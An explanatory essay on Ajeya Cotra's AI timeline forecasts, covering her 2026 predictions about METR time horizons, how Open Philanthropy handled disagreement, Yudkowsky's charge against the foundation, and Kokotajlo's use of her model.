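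Her January 2026 predictions were mostly about that year. The most closely watched prediction was about the time horizon measured by METR, where she now works. METR gives AI agents software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, just under five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours.

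By March she thought this forecast was much too low. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya (2026) traced the mistake to a rule of thumb that horizons double twice a year. Recent growth had been faster, and extrapolating from five hours to the end of 2026 gives very different results depending on the period chosen.

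| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024–2025 | about 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once in six attempts, and four of them every time. METR had measured how long humans took on only five of those 19 tasks, and the other times were estimates. Cotra doubted that her colleagues could write enough hard tasks to measure the true figure by December.

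Her other January predictions included these:

- **Mathematics:** she was about 80% sure that AI would be able to solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 models had reached gold-medal scores without solving that year's hardest problem. She thought AI would probably still not be able to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish.
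- **Benchmarks:** she predicted a top score of 169 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests, up from 154. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method on 4 November, so a raw December score may not be a fair check.
- **AI research:** she gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. The failures that Owen and Bye found in October make this very unlikely.

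Some other forecasters had told Cotra in January that 10% was a bit high. In March she thought it was about right again, because she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out full automation. She considered full automation much more likely in the next three or five years than in 2026. Neither post gives a new median year for TAI.

### Task length and training feedback

Alexander treats METR's horizons as a test of the report's short-horizon anchor, but they measure how long tasks are, not how long a model waits for feedback in training. A better test is whether developers have used the computation the anchor calls for without getting TAI. The anchor's median is about 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. GPT-3 took about 10²³, and six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year would bring the largest training run to roughly 10²⁹ in the same units. On this rough count, developers are still short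 by a factor of nearly 70 and would close the gap in about two years at that rate.

Long time horizons may still be evidence that less is needed for TAI. Cotra argued in March that long projects are usually easier to divide than short ones. For example, a team can split a month of software work into parts, but several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks could together take on projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others.

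She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Her colleague Tom Cunningham suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. Counting the mentions of horses in *Anna Karenina* might take one reader ten hours, but 300 people with a page or so each could finish in about a minute. METR chose tasks that are hard to divide, so its horizons describe continuous work by one agent. Automating AI research would involve thousands of agents working together, and the horizons are a poor guide to what they could do.

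## How Cotra and Open Philanthropy handled disagreement

Open Philanthropy handled disagreements among its staff and advisers in two ways. It tried to resolve them through worldview investigations such as Bio Anchors. Because some disagreements, such as how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a person's, may never be resolved, it also practiced worldview diversification, dividing its money among several sets of moral and factual assumptions instead of committing it all to one.

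Open Philanthropy divided its budget among three worldviews: one centred on people alive today, one on farmed animals and one, called long-termist, on the far future. A reader of the AMA asked whether the foundation also split the money within each share, for example between short and long AI timelines. Cotra answered that it had no firm divisions beyond the three. How far the foundation acted on short timelines therefore depended on the judgement of whoever managed the long-termist money.

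### What the forecast was for

Cotra wanted forecasts to help decide how to divide the long-termist share between AI risk and other threats to humanity's survival, such as pandemics. TAI's arrival date also affects how long today's work can matter. She thought people could predictably influence the world for more than several hundred years mainly through "lock-in", technology that passes on values almost unchanged. Her example was a space probe with error-correcting instructions for creating the kind of digital life its makers value. TAI would probably speed up research on such technology. That may be why many people act as if their work now can affect the world after TAI only by changing how its arrival goes.

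Another use was deciding when to spend. At the time of the AMA, Cotra was trying to estimate how much the "last long-termist dollar", the final dollar the foundation would give from that share, could reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a grant today would do less good per dollar than that last dollar, the foundation should keep the money. When asked what she would do with $10 billion, Cotra said she did not know of enough opportunities she would be excited to support to spend it all, and expected more and better ones in the medium term. This argument for saving is weaker if TAI comes sooner.

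Cotra published the report only as a draft on LessWrong because some people working on AI risk feared that wider publicity would encourage others to build more powerful systems. She was not convinced that this risk outweighed the benefits of helping people understand what to expect and finding out whether she was wrong. Neither her manager nor the foundation had pressed this concern, but she respected the judgement of the people who had. She guessed that, as a result, very few people outside effective altruism and AI safety had heard of the report. The foundation planned to seek outsiders' views on timelines in a separate project.

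### A better fact, a better model or a different weighing

Kokotajlo had asked whether timelines research was worth his time. He suspected that even if he moved everyone's median from 2050 to 2032, people would still choose their work mostly by tractability, neglectedness and personal fit. Cotra thought such a shift would change Open Philanthropy's priorities and should change many people's careers, especially if they were just starting out. She added that the foundation was already working on projects that might convince it of much shorter timelines.

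She then described three reasons why "Bob" might disagree with "Alice" about a date. The first is that Bob may know a fact that Alice doesn't. If he has studied hardware and can show that optical computing will progress faster than she assumed, Alice will often thank him and adopt his number.

Bob may also have a better model. Suppose Alice guessed at future spending on AI, while Bob works out how revenue from early AI systems would pay for more research. Alice may hesitate to adopt his model because she suspects that two of her simplifications push the date in opposite directions, and Bob has corrected only one. But she will often accept his model and adjust something else.

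Two people may also disagree because they weigh the same facts differently. Cotra thought most large, lasting disagreements about AI were like this, including hers with Kokotajlo over how much weight to give meta-learning (learning to learn), sudden takeoff and AI's low revenue.

Disagreements about how to weigh considerations are hard to settle because the judgements are partly intuitive and depend on dozens of other beliefs. One person can reframe the question or trace it to a deeper disagreement, but this usually takes many hours of conversation, and what persuades one listener may not persuade another. Cotra thought effective altruists put too little work into better facts and models because they saw that the largest disagreements lay elsewhere. She agreed with them about that, but said they might underestimate how hard it is to change anyone's mind on those larger disagreements.

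Cotra suggested that bets on nearer events might help resolve disagreements, though people worry about being right about the big picture and losing on a technicality. She also suggested surveying people whom the other side tends to trust, provided they had heard the best arguments for both views and thought hard about them. She saw progress in AI forecasting largely as turning disputes about the distant future into narrower questions that someone could answer.

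Richard Ngo, another reader, asked whether she worried more about objections to particular assumptions (the inside view) or about the general difficulty of forecasting (the outside view). Cotra spent most of her effort on the inside view, because those objections usually imply that a forecast should move in a particular direction. Outside-view arguments can conflict. For example, following the advice to "be very uncertain" spreads the probability out and so raises the chance of TAI very soon, but the poor record of people who predict something extraordinary very soon is a reason to lower it.

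A reader replied that the two together suggest a wide distribution with somewhat more weight on later dates, and worried that Cotra was looking only where it was easy to look. Cotra accepted the first point and said she often made her distributions wider than felt reasonable.

### What had changed her mind by 2021

Cotra had no view on timelines until 2016, when Karnofsky's post made her take early TAI seriously. Over the next few years, conversations with him and the foundation's technical advisers moved her further in that direction. She found the comparison with the brain appealing, and people who confidently rejected it did not seem to have strong arguments. In 2019, studying the advisers' reasoning, and horizon length in particular, made her more sceptical, but comments on an early draft then moved her part of the way back. The influences she described were all arguments or conversations,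 and she did not mention GPT-2 or GPT-3, although OpenAI released both during these years.

This fits her answer to a question about her mistakes. She thought most of her important ones were errors of general reasoning rather than ignorance of facts. In AI forecasting, facts take a lot of work to collect, are hard to connect to the distant future, and are likely to be out of date within a year. She said she had improved mostly by doing her job, and she did not recommend reasoning exercises.

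The report's largest known error is a factual one about the rate of algorithmic progress. But Cotra had no good measurement of that rate at the frontier in 2020, which also supports her point that such facts are hard to get.

### How the later changes fit

Sorting the later changes by Cotra's own categories gives a mixed result.

| Change | Best fit | Why the fit is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Computation was cheaper than she had assumed | Better fact | This is the clearest case |
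| Algorithms improved faster | Better fact | She had also slowed the measured trend by judgement |
| Training needs more data per parameter (Chinchilla) | Better fact | People with different models disagreed about which way it moved the date |
| Investment and automation speed up research | Better model | The strength of the effect is still largely a guess |
| Automating AI research is enough for TAI | Better model | It also changes what she was forecasting |
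| Learning to learn matters less | Different weighing | It followed mostly from the lower bar for TAI |

Cotra's 2021 example of a better model, in which revenue from AI pays for more research, is close to what Davidson later built. Her change of view on learning to learn is more surprising, because that topic was the centre of her disagreement with Kokotajlo and the change came from her lower bar for TAI rather than from new evidence about learning. This roughly matches what she told him in 2021, that research on a different subject might change her mind.

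In her August 2022 update, Cotra attributed most of the changes to thinking and talking with people rather than to events. She also described two pressures on her judgement. She had an incentive to move slowly, because a large change would make her earlier forecast look less reasonable. She also felt social pressure to agree with the people around her, among whom short timelines had become common. In the AMA, she had admitted that she would do her job better if she worried less about experts thinking she was dumb. Outsiders can't tell which pressure was stronger, but a forecaster is more exposed to both when she changes her mind after conversations than after a measurement.

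The update also affected spending less than her answer to Kokotajlo had implied. Shorter timelines were in theory a reason to spend more on AI risk, but the foundation had already wanted to do so and lacked people to find and assess grants, not money. Cotra later moved into that work. According to 80,000 Hours, she led the foundation's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, before she left for METR.

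Looking back on 2024, Cotra tried to settle part of her disagreement with Kokotajlo using near-term events, as she had suggested in the AMA. Both would have counted AI assistants that shopped and booked meetings as evidence for shorter timelines, so the absence of such assistants had to be some evidence for longer ones. The strength of that evidence depended on whether superintelligence by 2027 would require such assistants by 2024. Many people firmly believed it would, Kokotajlo hardly believed it at all, and Cotra was in between.

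Benchmark scores had risen about twice as fast as she had expected. She said that if the assistants had come too, her timelines would have matched his. She now also deferred heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, because they understood the arguments she cared about and had far more practical experience with the latest systems.

### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had long rejected the whole method of Bio Anchors. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm that no measure of algorithmic progress would capture. He argued that if deep learning was not going to succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find something better first. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that no such paradigm has appeared, but that Yudkowsky was basically right to expect a date before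 2050, because deep learning itself advanced quickly.

Yudkowsky (2025) made a broader accusation that December in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He argued that Open Philanthropy had badly mistaken views, that these views controlled its funding, and that it promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His main examples were Cotra's report, with its median of about 30 years, and a report by Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him that these two reports represented the outlook MIRI would have to address if it wanted money.

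He asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines and higher estimates of risk had real power over large grants or over what the foundation promoted. He would not accept evidence that the foundation tolerated dissent, or its statements that TAI was 10% likely by 2036. He compared those statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance of serious flooding within the week.

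In the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at a centre Open Philanthropy funded accepted the post's summary that, around 2020, the foundation's beliefs included a median timeline of about 30 years and roughly a 10% chance of ruin. The researcher argued that these beliefs did little to shape technical grants, because people usually prefer to prepare for early and dangerous AI, where their work can make more difference. Another commenter thought most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at such scenarios.

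The person who oversaw the foundation's AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, also replied. He now thinks TAI is more likely than not by about 2031, and he conceded that his 2021 forecast, which gave 50% by 2060, might count as a bad one. But he said that good decisions are possible even with a poor forecast. He had spent considerable time on what to do if TAI were only ten, five or three years away. Many people with the shortest timelines had wanted the foundation to favor alignment research over policy work, or to spend money as fast as it could, and he still thinks both would have been mistakes.

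Cotra's answers from 2021 and 2022 support both sides. She said a 2032 median would change the foundation's priorities, so its beliefs about timelines did matter to funding. Her later remark about the shortage of grantmakers suggests those beliefs had little effect on total spending, though it is weak evidence about which projects got the money. The foundation was also looking for reasons to shorten its timelines. A contributor to Davidson's model, which did shorten them, said its basic argument was in place by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. This shows serious internal dissent, but not the control over funding that Yudkowsky had asked about.

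The charge of promotion is weak for 2020, when Cotra was trying to limit the report's audience. It is stronger for 2021, when Karnofsky summarised the report for the general public. Even then, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard and still found the method useful (*“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, 2021).

Yudkowsky also accused effective altruists in Oxford of holding these views. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, answered with the results of a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight participants had given medians of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079 without seeing one another's. The middle value, 2034, was also Ord's own. This is good evidence against the charge about Oxford, though the sample was only eight people at one institute. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, added that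 people close to Open Philanthropy had generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did.

Others objected to calling the forecast wrong at all. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra's 2020 definition of TAI was demanding, and his own median for AI that meets it is still about 2045. One LessWrong commenter compared her record with Yudkowsky's half-joking predictions, including an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030. The commenter thought hers would prove better if AI able to replace humanity came after 2037. Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly said nobody knew, and that this was better than a detailed forecast based on false premises.

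Owen Cotton-Barratt had called the reports earnest attempts to reason in public. Yudkowsky agreed, but did not think good intentions were a defence. He said the foundation had never understood how hard it is to keep one's timelines from drifting towards whatever suits funders and friends. As further evidence, he cited a contest for essays challenging the foundation's views on AI, and said all the prize money went to arguments for later dates or lower risk.

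A commenter offered the superforecasters of 2022 as a counterexample. If forecasters had been telling the foundation what it wanted to hear, this group should have expected fast growth in AI spending. But they predicted that the most expensive training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, while Cotra had predicted billion-dollar runs by 2025. They more likely underestimated AI, as most people did. Still, neither the contest nor the superforecasters' predictions can show what researchers left out of their grant applications.

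### What Kokotajlo did with the model

Kokotajlo said in the LessWrong thread that he had gone through the spreadsheet from Cotra's report, changed each input to the value he thought right, and got a median of about 2030. He regards his later work as building on hers. Yudkowsky objected that a method which gives 2050 or 2030 equally well only makes an intuition look more rigorous. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central part. Yudkowsky's objection is fair if the model is meant to produce a date by itself, but it is weaker if the model is meant to show which inputs two people disagree about, which is how Cotra and Kokotajlo used it in the AMA.

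A reader of the AMA asked about writing stories of how AI might turn out, and Cotra said she would love to see more. Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in 2021. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, later extended the approach in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. One of them said in the thread that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year, not a confident prediction. The median can be later than the most likely year because the remaining probability is spread over decades.

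The group has guessed that AI will begin to improve itself in earnest once it can handle tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. If that means 120 to 520 working hours, AI would reach that range between early 2027 and the spring of 2029, assuming the length of tasks it can handle doubles every four to seven months from the 12 hours that METR estimated in early 2026. METR's figures may not translate directly into the ability the group has in mind, so AI could reach the threshold earlier or later than these dates.
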